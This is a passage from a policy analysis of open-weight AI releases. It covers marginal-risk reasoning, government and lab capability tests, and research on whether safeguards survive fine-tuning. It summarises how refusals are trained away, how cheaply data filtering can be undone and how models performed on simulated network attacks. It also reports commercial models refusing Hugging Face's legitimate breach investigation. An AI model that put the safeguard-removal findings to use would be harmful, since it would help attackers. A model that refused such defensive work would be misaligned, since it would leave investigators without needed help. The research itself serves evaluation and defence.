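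How serious this is depends largely on the capability. A developer can probably leave detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses out of a programming assistant without making it much worse at programming, so the pathogen clause could allow open release of nearly all useful models. An equally neutral clause on cyberattacks might keep the best programming models closed.

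## Marginal risk: what an open release adds

Even a narrow prohibition needs a way to separate dangerous releases from harmless ones. If a model would help an attacker no more than a public library does, banning it protects nobody. The usual approach is to estimate how much harm the release would add:

> Marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. For a pandemic pathogen, it depends on how many people try to make one, how likely each of them is to succeed, and how many people a success would kill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people try each year, that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance with existing tools, and that a success would kill a million people. The expected harm without developer B's release is 200 × 0.00001 × 1,000,000, or 2,000 deaths a year. If another 20 people try because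 B's weights are available, and the weights raise everyone's chance to 1.5 in 100,000, the expected harm rises by 1,300 to 3,300 deaths a year.

A release can also reduce harm. If B's model helped laboratories develop vaccines faster, a successful attack would kill fewer people, and the marginal risk could be negative.

The expected harm without the release is the harder figure to estimate, because once B publishes, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. It includes the harm people would have done with other tools, such as models that other developers have yet to publish. If a rival would publish an equally capable model six months later, B's release adds only half a year of harm, or about 650 deaths. But the rival can make the same calculation about B, so each developer may consider its own release fairly harmless, although 1,300 fewer people a year would die if neither published.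 An international red line would bind both developers, so its drafters should compare the releases with a world in which neither happens.

### A research framework becomes American policy

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the comparison into a procedure with six steps, which they based on the way computer-security experts analyse threats. Applied to the pathogen clause, it would run like this:

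1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. A lone amateur and a state laboratory need separate analyses.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open-weight models, for example from textbooks and search engines.
3. List the existing defences, such as companies that check orders for synthetic DNA.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, given those defences.
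5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition, since defences can improve too.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to two dangers and got different results. They judged the marginal risk low for software that searches automatically for security flaws. Such tools existed long before language models, defenders use them too, and in early 2024 the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models this way. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had been able to make these in Photoshop for years, but open models let people with no skill make them, and users could fine-tune a model to depict a particular person. Several of the researchers worked for organisations with an interest in openness, including Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, but their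 finding on fake images shows that the method does not always favour publication.

They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that none of the six was enough to demonstrate a marginal risk, not that the studies were wrong. They acknowledged that the procedure covers only dangers somebody has thought of and offers no way to weigh a risk against the benefits of publishing. A legislator could use it to learn that B's model adds 1,300 expected deaths a year, but not to decide whether that is too many.

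The idea of marginal risk entered American policy in July 2024 through a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. President Biden's executive order on AI had required the report, which covered powerful models with widely available weights. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater for open-weight models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from weaker AI models and other technology, and greater than the risk from weights already in circulation. NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them. According to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the government would gather evidence, including on how quickly open models catch up with closed ones, and act on it if necessary, possibly by restricting access.

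Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA's view that quantifying marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" even with perfect predictions of future models' performance. NTIA also feared that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after the models were public.

President Trump rescinded the order behind the report in January 2025, as the Centre for Future Generations notes, but governments have since begun to do some of the measuring. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, the Chinese model that alarmed Washington in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. Evidence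 can therefore be available before the weights are released, at least when a developer offers its model as a service first, although Moonshot did not need either institute's permission to publish them.

The judgement about security flaws is out of date. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, and stated that assumption, as their sixth step requires. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that Britain's AISI had seen, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Anyone who still cites the 2024 result needs to repeat the analysis with current models.

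### Why both sides invoke it

Open-weight developers like the marginal risk measure because it requires regulators to show that a release adds risk. Meta, Microsoft and Mozilla all urged NTIA to use it. GitHub told the agency that the available evidence did not justify government restrictions, and the data company Databricks wanted open weights allowed "even at the frontier level". A year later, Brooks's argument in AI Frontiers also relied on the lack of evidence for an added danger.

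People who want a prohibition can also use marginal risk to exempt most models from it. A red line that applied only to releases with a large marginal risk of mass casualties would spare the programming assistants and translation models that open-weight developers mostly publish. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on epidemics, told NTIA that it was important to consider marginal risk.

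The two sides can accept the same formula and still disagree, because nobody knows most of the numbers in it. Brooks wants confident evidence of harm before a government restricts a model, while a supporter of red lines wants confident evidence of safety before a developer does something irreversible. Kapoor and colleagues called the research insufficient, but that doesn't settle the dispute for either side, because missing evidence of a danger is a reason to do more research.

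### The internet, open models or closed models

The answer also changes with the baseline. In a hypothetical case, 15 in 100 untrained people could complete a difficult laboratory procedure with B's weights after somebody has removed the refusals. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

| What people could use instead | How many in 100 would succeed | What B's release adds |
|---|---|---|
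| Internet searches | 10 | 5, an increase of 50% |
| The best existing open-weight model | 13 | 2, an increase of 15% |
| A's closed model with its safeguards working | 11 | 4, an increase of 36% |
| A's closed model after a successful jailbreak | 16 | Nothing |

B could truthfully call its model harmless and a critic could truthfully call it alarming, simply by choosing different rows.

Internet searches are a good baseline for measuring how much AI as a whole has changed a danger, which matters to anyone drafting a rule for every developer. When tools better than search are already public, existing open-weight models are a more sensible baseline for deciding on one more release. David Sacks argued along these lines in July 2026. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he saw no reason to stop American models from doing what Chinese models already did, and mentioned that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical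 security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. The bug count came from one developer who had used the model, not from a controlled test.

Sacks's reasoning is sound if the new model is a substitute for the old one. But two models with the same test scores can differ in how much they cost to run, how easily people can fine-tune them and how often they produce false information, any of which could matter to an attacker. NTIA also warned that its definition did not imply that distributing an unsafe open model was wise just because equally unsafe systems existed.

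Comparing B with closed models is the most relevant test of whether a law should treat open release differently. It is also the easiest comparison to distort, because a critic of open weights can assume that A's safeguards always work and a defender can assume that they never do. Kapoor and colleagues warned against taking the safety of closed models for granted and recommended checking how well their safeguards work. In the example, that means finding out how many people can jailbreak A's model and how quickly A stops them. If only one attacker in fifty succeeds before A closes the account, the last row of the table applies to very few attackers.

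An attacker would use the most helpful tool available, so the fairest baseline is the best of all the alternatives. NTIA's three conditions come close to this, because a risk counts only if it exceeds the risk from every alternative. This baseline, like the fourth draft of the pathogen clause, favours developers that follow the leaders.

### Small additions that compound

A baseline that moves with each release also lets small increases add up, which is that draft's other weakness. Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds no more than 10% to the help already available, and gives today's level a score of 100. If five developers publish in turn, the score can rise to 110, 121, 133, 146 and finally 161. Each release passes the 10% test, but together they give an untrained person 61% more help, an increase that no developer could lawfully have provided in a single release.

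Real steps can be larger than this. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% when the British and American institutes tested it, while GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for such work a month earlier, had scored 24%. K3's score was a third higher, though benchmark scores do not measure harm directly.

A regulator could combine the 10% test with an absolute limit, say a score of 130. The third developer in the series would then have to withhold its model, even though it added no more than the two before it. That seems unfair, and it is a familiar complaint from companies that are catching up. But without an absolute limit, the test can never stop a gradual rise, no matter how far it goes.

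In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assessed gpt-oss, the open-weight model the company published in August 2025. They advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could bring open models to a dangerous level through small increases in risk.

OpenAI's researchers also described how rivals' models affected its decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities, rates a model "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. Because OpenAI could do little about gpt-oss after releasing it, the researchers gave more weight than in earlier releases to what the model added to existing technology. They compared it with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot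 and Alibaba. If those companies had published nothing, the same gpt-oss would have added more, and OpenAI would have found the release harder to defend. A developer's limit can therefore loosen because of competitors' releases, even when its own model has not changed. Absolute thresholds such as "High" are meant to keep this in check, but each company sets its own.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

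Besides testing gpt-oss as the public would receive it, Wallace and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could, assuming an attacker with technical expertise and perhaps several million dollars to spend on computing. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero. For biology, they then trained it on questions about pathogens and laboratory methods while it used a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on 264 security puzzles that require breaking into a program or decoding a message.

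In biology, the altered gpt-oss did slightly better than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the company's four tests and worse on the other three. OpenAI had rated o3 below High. On outside tests by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, the altered model performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1. The altered model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The researchers concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered.

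The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. The altered model scored below o3 throughout, and none of the models completed an attack on the simulated networks without hints. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker might manage that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but so many failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

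This is a much better method than counting how often a model refuses, since it tests what C can do with B's weights. The researchers did not give the rival open models the same dangerous training, so they probably overstated what gpt-oss added to them. But they also used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent the most an attacker could get by jailbreaking it. Ordinary users never had that version, and gpt-oss would have added more compared with the o3 that the public could use.

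OpenAI was also judging its own product, and most of its tests used harmless substitutes for the real tasks. Even if every result is right, it applies to a model from August 2025. Wallace and colleagues expected that, if progress continued, even small open models might eventually reach the High level. Their results are very weak evidence about Kimi K3 or Muse Spark Open.

### A trial with 153 beginners

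*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether a beginner with a chatbot can work with living cells, which test scores cannot show. Between June and August 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

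The participants had to work out how to use a pipette accurately, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure genetic material. They received safety training and a short course on using chatbots, but no instructions for the experiments. Together, the tasks imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

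The main measure was whether people completed all three central tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. In growing cells, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% without it, but that difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the individual steps of most tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and ingredients.

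Brooks could cite the main result as support for his view that AI gives bad actors little advantage. It is less reassuring than it first appears, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, their best estimate was that AI raised the success rate for a typical task by a factor of 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the success rate, to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a tenfold effect very unlikely for those models and those beginners, but it cannot show whether the AI was useless or moderately useful.

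The study also did not measure the marginal risk of an open release. It compared closed models with the internet, so it bears on the first row of the earlier table. It is more relevant to open weights than that comparison suggests, because the companies' safety classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content, were switched off. The participants therefore had something closer to an open-weight copy of each model than to the service an ordinary customer gets.

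Other parts of the design limit what can be inferred from it about a real attack. Success was easier because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. But a determined attacker could spend more than eight weeks, have some training in biology, or use newer models with specialised tools. Hong and colleagues cautioned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

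### Tests of Chinese open-weight models in 2026

Government institutes have mostly tested newer open-weight models for hacking ability. AISI gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 70 short security tasks and let them attack a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open models did about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier.

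GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of the simulated attack on average. In the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the strongest American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that K3 can attack small and poorly defended companies without human help once someone has given it a way into the network. On ExploitBench, K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker likes on the target. The strongest models did so in about half of the 41 cases.

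The security company Irregular ran K3 on its own machines, and its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was particularly good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack. This independent result makes it less likely that the governments' small set of tests exaggerated K3's ability.

K3 could do clearly more than earlier open models, but nothing that closed models couldn't already do. However, the institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full capability. An ordinary customer would have faced those safeguards, while K3 did not stop the testers from attempting attacks at all. For a criminal, a closed model's practical advantage over K3 is therefore smaller than the gap in scores, and K3 may even be more useful.

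Price also affects the calculation, because the same money buys more attempts with a cheaper model. AISI estimated that one long run against the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Someone could run V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts matter only if the weaker model has some chance of succeeding, and V4-Pro got considerably less far than GLM-5.2.

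The simulated networks had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. The results therefore show what a model can do to an easy target but do not measure how many real companies would suffer. Unlike Wallace and colleagues, who tried to draw out gpt-oss's best performance, AISI made no special effort to do so with the open models it tested, so its results probably understate their abilities slightly. All these tests date from the summer of 2026, so they do not cover Muse Spark Open.

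The public evidence is much more limited for biology. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. The beginners in the 2025 trial received plenty of detailed but wrong advice, which did not help them. CAISI's result is a good reason to worry about GLM-5.2's refusals, but it does not show that the model could help anyone make a pathogen.

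### Whether openness helps the defenders

The best example of a defender who needed an open-weight model comes from the July attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms this need, though people sometimes exaggerate it. The company's own AI-assisted monitoring had detected the break-in. To reconstruct what the attacker had done, its staff needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, full of real attack commands. They first sent the log to leading commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally have taken days.

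Fortune (2026), citing a later report by Hugging Face, identifies the models that refused as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. They refused "a large part" of the work, but not all of it. GLM-5.2 helped investigate the attack but did not detect it. The attacking agents ran on OpenAI's closed models, so in this case only the defenders used the open-weight model.

Hugging Face has an interest in promoting open-weight models, but it disclosed an embarrassing breach to tell this story and said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. Running the model on its own machines also kept stolen passwords and the attacker's data from leaving the company.

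Closed labs could solve part of the problem by approving investigators in advance, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos to selected security partners. But a small company that has just discovered a break-in may not be approved, and even an approved company might be unwilling to send its passwords to a supplier. Open-weight models therefore have an advantage in investigating break-ins, and any estimate of their marginal risk in cybersecurity should subtract the attacks they help to prevent or contain.

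Whether an open release's benefit to defenders outweighs its harm depends on how quickly defenders act. They can use a model to find and fix a flaw, but every company that runs the software must then install the fix, and an attacker needs only one company that hasn't. AISI regards the months between a closed model and its open equivalent as time to prepare, since companies with access to the closed model can look for flaws before everyone has the same ability. This supports giving defenders a head start, which a short delay before open release would provide. But defenders can lose that advantage if the closed model refuses to help them, as Hugging Face's experience shows.

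Biology may be different. Amodei expected defence to take years, and in his July post for Anthropic he worried that sufficiently capable models might let people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons with widely available materials. Even if an AI model designed a vaccine in an afternoon, nobody could vaccinate a population overnight, the way a software company can send a repair to millions of computers.

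One reply, suggested by Kapoor and colleagues, is that information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack, so governments might achieve more by controlling later stages. Brooks similarly argues that good instructions are much less useful if the companies that sell synthetic DNA refuse suspicious orders. The 2025 trial gives this view some support, because most of its beginners failed even with the materials in front of them. But the models it tested often got the DNA wrong, and Amodei was writing about models that would not. Controls on DNA orders would also have to work in every country that sells synthetic DNA.

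The testing that Amodei wants before release can measure how much a model helps a beginner. His argument also depends on how fast factories could produce a vaccine and how many people would accept it, which governments would have to estimate separately because model testing can't measure them. Governments could make a fast response more likely by investing in vaccine production, whatever they decide about open weights.

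The same model may therefore reduce harm in one field and increase it in another. To share its model's ability to repair software without also sharing its knowledge of virology, B would have to remove that knowledge in a way that nobody could easily reverse.

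## Whether open-weight models can keep their safeguards

A legal test that counts only safeguards able to survive modification favours closed labs while open-weight models' refusals are easy to remove. If an open-weight developer could publish a model that gave no dangerous help with pathogens however anyone modified it, the developer could pass that test too, and a regulator would have little reason to treat open release differently for that capability. Much of the legal dispute therefore depends on how much effort it takes to undo a published model's safeguards, which researchers can measure.

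### Why refusals are easy to remove

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of its training. The developer later teaches it to refuse dangerous requests, using far fewer examples. This changes how the model responds but leaves the knowledge in the weights, so further training can reverse the refusals without teaching the model anything new. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that a small number of harmful examples can be enough to do this. Filters are even easier to remove, because they are separate programs that a user can leave out.

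The Centre for Future Generations reports that hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss with refusals removed appeared after its release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) argues that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. An open-weight developer therefore cannot promise permanent safeguards. It can at most make them so expensive or difficult to remove that very few people succeed.

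### Training a model to resist tampering

During training, a developer can simulate attempts to remove the safeguards and adjust the weights so that those attempts achieve less. The best-known method of this kind is TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues presented in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (August 2024). They used it to protect refusals and to restrict knowledge about weapons, and reported that the safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights. They hoped that such methods would help open-weight models comply with regulation.

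Four months later, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined TAR and another new method, and warned against relying on either because small mistakes in testing can make a safeguard look much more durable than it is. A safeguard that holds against the attacks its inventors tried may fail against a slightly different one. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left TAR out of the defences it compared with its own. Other researchers had by then found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

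A related technique, unlearning, is meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Tse and colleagues report that it tends to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. In one case, training on as few as ten examples about unrelated subjects undid the effect of the leading methods. Fine-tuning could therefore restore the knowledge by accident.

Researchers have proposed dozens of defences but test them against different attacks and with different measures. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix this with a set of nine attacks, tested on 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. Until regulators settle on such a common test, a developer can choose the one that makes its model look safest.

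### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can also prevent a model from learning the dangerous material by removing it from the training text. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, tried this with biology, training several models from scratch with 6.9 billion parameters each. For some of the models, they first removed documents that contained at least two terms associated with biological threats, which was about 8% of the documents. In a more selective version, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

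The researchers then tested the models on biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Models can guess the answers to multiple-choice questions. On the public test the researchers started from, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a harder format in which the model never saw the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably harm their general knowledge or reasoning.

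O'Brien and colleagues next trained the filtered models on the subject removed from their training data, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after initial training. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles did not restore the dangerous knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly defeated the safeguards added to the others.

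A safeguard ten times better than a weak one may still be weak. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that anyone with a suitable collection of text could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues had expected the text to be harder to obtain than the computing. The harmless test material they used belonged to a project that had cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble. The difficulty of assembling it would probably stop an amateur working alone, but not a well-funded group, which could then publish the restored model for everyone else.

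The researchers also acknowledge that their models were small and much weaker than commercial ones of the same size, and that answering questions about viruses is much less than helping someone make one. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI's researchers studied a version of filtering for gpt-oss and found it ineffective. The results may differ because one team filtered more thoroughly, but developers seldom publish enough detail for outsiders to tell.

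### Filtering experiments in 2026

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual words and parts of words instead of whole documents, so that a useful article with one dangerous paragraph could stay in the training data. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the rest of biology. After filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

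The filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and did not get noticeably worse at other subjects. Filtering had a stronger effect on larger models. This is encouraging for B, whose models are far larger than any in these experiments, although nobody has shown that the trend continues to that size. Rathi and Radford could still teach the filtered models to refuse medical questions, so a developer can combine the two safeguards.

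The study by Maiwald and colleagues, which appeared in October 2026, is more discouraging. They worked with protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein, and developers usually publish their weights. The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion parameters without any viral proteins. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left them about as good at predicting others. But training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost ability, for no more than about $80 even with the largest model.

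Most of the relevant sequences are public, so the expense of finding data offered no protection here. Model size offered a little, since the 3-billion-parameter model took roughly three to six times as much computing to restore as the one with 650 million parameters. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, a model a hundred times larger would cost about $8,000 to restore, which is too little to deter a serious group. Maiwald and colleagues measured predictions about proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and they tested only one family of models. They concluded that developers might also have to control access to the models or to the data. B can't control access to its model after publishing the weights, and controlling access to the data would need the cooperation of whoever holds it.

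### Modules that a developer can remove

Another drawback of filtering is that legitimate users lose the capability too. A developer that wanted to serve both vaccine researchers and the public would have to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes a way to get both from one training run. The research was done by the company AE Studio and Anthropic, and Amodei cited it in his July post for Anthropic as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

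One method adds small modules to the main network, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, but the main network learns from it only some of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module. The developer can switch the module on for a trusted laboratory and off for everyone else, or delete it before publishing the weights.

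Roland and colleagues tested module deletion on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. In a model with 800 million parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as training a separate model without the relevant data, and the lost ability was much harder to restore than after unlearning. The results held in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The method also worked better than filtering when half of the training data had no subject label, which is useful because nobody can label the whole internet correctly.

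This would be a workable compromise for B. It could publish its model without the virology module and offer the complete version to approved laboratories through a service, so it would have to behave like a closed lab only for virology.

The evidence is not yet strong enough for a regulator to rely on. Roland and colleagues tested whether the deleted knowledge would come back by training their models on only about half a million tokens, about 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used. They describe this as a test against a limited adversary and expect someone with more data to recover part of the ability. They measured how well the models predicted text and did not test them on dangerous tasks. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Meta's Muse Spark Open is about 160 times larger than their largest model.

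### Supplying the missing information

A model that has never read about a subject can still understand a document about it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer to each question. A user can do the same by pasting in a scientific paper or connecting the model to a search engine. One safeguard that developers add after training made the models worse at using such passages, so it complemented the filtering. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the passage.

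This weakness may matter less than it seems, because someone who already has the right paper can read it, and the model adds only what the reader could not have worked out alone. O'Brien and colleagues make this point about search engines. The argument is persuasive for a fact the text states plainly, but less so for an untrained person with fifty technical papers, who may need a model to explain them and notice which ones contradict each other. A capable model could do that from its general knowledge of science, which no developer wants to remove.

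Hacking ability is harder to remove by filtering the training data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in relatively few documents, as much of the knowledge about dangerous viruses does. To break into a computer, a model must read code, notice mistakes and plan several steps ahead, all of which it learns from ordinary code. If B removed every document about hacking, the model might not know the names of common attacks but could still find the flaw in a program. If B also removed the ordinary code, the model would be bad at programming and few people would want it.

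Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. The modular experiment included cybersecurity but does not settle the question. The researchers used academic papers on cybersecurity and measured how well the model predicted such papers. A model can predict them poorly and still be good at finding flaws in software.

### How often closed safeguards fail

A fair comparison would consider attacks on both A's model and B's. Rathi and Radford point out that people have found cheap ways around the filters on closed models too. Some closed labs also let customers fine-tune a model through the lab's own service, and Tse and colleagues note that this can override safety training. Thieves could also steal A's weights.

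The relevant measure is therefore the difference between the two models after realistic attacks on both. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people seek help with a pathogen over five years, and that 900 of them would get it from the unprotected weights of a capable model. A's filters and account checks stop all but 20. The refusals trained into B's published weights stop nobody for long, but if B's developer filters the training data, only 50 people get the help. Suppose also that if thieves steal A's weights, they do so early and publish them.

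| Model | Expected number who get dangerous help |
|---|---|
| A, with a 14% chance of theft | 143 |
| A, with a 1% chance of theft | 29 |
| B, with refusals only | 900 |
| B, with filtered training data | 50 |

With these figures, B's filtered model is safer than A's model when A's security is poor, and less safe when A's security is good. A could also filter its training data and have both protections. If both companies take every available precaution, A's closed model should still be at least as safe against misuse by strangers. But a prohibition sets a limit and does not require B to be as safe as A. If the limit in this example were 60, A would have to improve its security and B would have to filter its data, and then both could release their models.

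B's failures may also be harder to fix. A can repair a filter within hours, but if testers find that B's filtering missed something, B may have to train the model again from the beginning, at full cost. Casper and colleagues observe that a developer may discover such a mistake only at the end of a long training run. If the law required a proper test, B would at least discover it before publication.

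### A test that an open-weight model could pass

A regulator could treat B's model as compliant if independent testers, with the full weights and a stated budget, could not make it give an untrained person more help than the clause allows. The budget is necessary because no safeguard can survive unlimited effort. For the result to mean much, the test would have to meet several conditions:

- The testers, not B, choose the attacks. The reassessment of TAR showed how misleading a developer's own choice can be.
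- The budget matches what a skilled and well-funded C could spend. The clause protects against untrained people, but C has to remove the safeguards only once before untrained people can download the result.
- The testers combine attacks, for example by fine-tuning the model and also giving it documents and a search engine.
- They measure the help against a baseline of people who have the same documents and existing tools but not the model.
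- They leave a margin for the future. If a safeguard costs $100,000 to remove today and the price halves every year, it will cost $12,500 in three years, and the weights will still be public.

Parts of this test already have support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends judging open-weight models by the harm they could do after malicious fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues propose a similar standard in a framework that Z.ai, itself an open-weight developer, wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI. Under the framework, a developer may publish the weights without restriction only if the risk is broadly acceptable even after someone maliciously alters the model. If the risk is tolerable only with further safeguards, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages. If the model crosses a red line, the developer should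 suspend the release. The framework is voluntary and sets no numerical threshold for "broadly acceptable", so a regulator would have to supply one.

Developers have rarely published tests of what their models can do once the safeguards are removed. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published in July 2025, provided software for such tests and found no public sign that the leading open-weight companies were running them rigorously. OpenAI published its worst-case test of gpt-oss in August 2025, but the model passed mainly because it was not very capable, and the test did not show that its safeguards would last.

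A weak model can still comply in that way. With a more capable model, B has the best chance of complying in biology, because it can leave out much of the dangerous knowledge and ask testers to try to put it back. No published result shows a frontier-sized model passing such a test. For hacking, no promising method exists yet, so a regulator would have to ignore B's safeguards and judge the model by everything its weights can do.

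## Whether prohibitions would concentrate frontier AI in fewer firms

As long as nobody knows how to release a capable programming model's weights without its hacking ability, a strict prohibition on that ability would eventually stop developers from releasing the weights of their best models. Open-weight advocates expect this to leave frontier AI to a few closed labs. But few companies can afford to train a frontier model anyway, so legislators need to know how much a prohibition would add to the concentration that training costs already cause.

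### What training costs already do

Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, told his investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, which reports the leaked remarks, adds that he expected the shortage to last at least three years. Liang had some incentive to blame the chip supply when explaining DeepSeek's position to investors, but no law on capabilities was holding him back.

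It takes much less computing power to follow the leading AI developers than to lead. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6×10^25 arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, a figure Epoch calls speculative. By its estimate, Moonshot used about one-eleventh as many to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released less than six months later. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, GPT-5 scores 150 and K2.5 scores 148.

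Training costs therefore limit who can be first much more than who can be a close second, and several of the close followers publish their weights. A prohibition that stopped them would remove competition that the cost of training has left in place. For that to happen, four things have to be true:

1. The line falls at or below the level of the best open-weight models, either now or soon.
2. Closed labs may still sell models that cross it.
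3. Customers cannot find an adequate substitute.
4. Prices rise or access gets worse as a result.

### How far open-weight models trail

Several groups have measured how far open models lag behind closed ones, using different methods. Epoch AI compares the best open and closed models on the ECI and averages the delay. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) updated Epoch's October 2025 estimate and found a slightly longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a separate Epoch index for hacking ability. Britain's AISI compared open models' scores on its own hacking tests with those of older closed models. CAISI (2026) estimated how far one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was behind the frontier.

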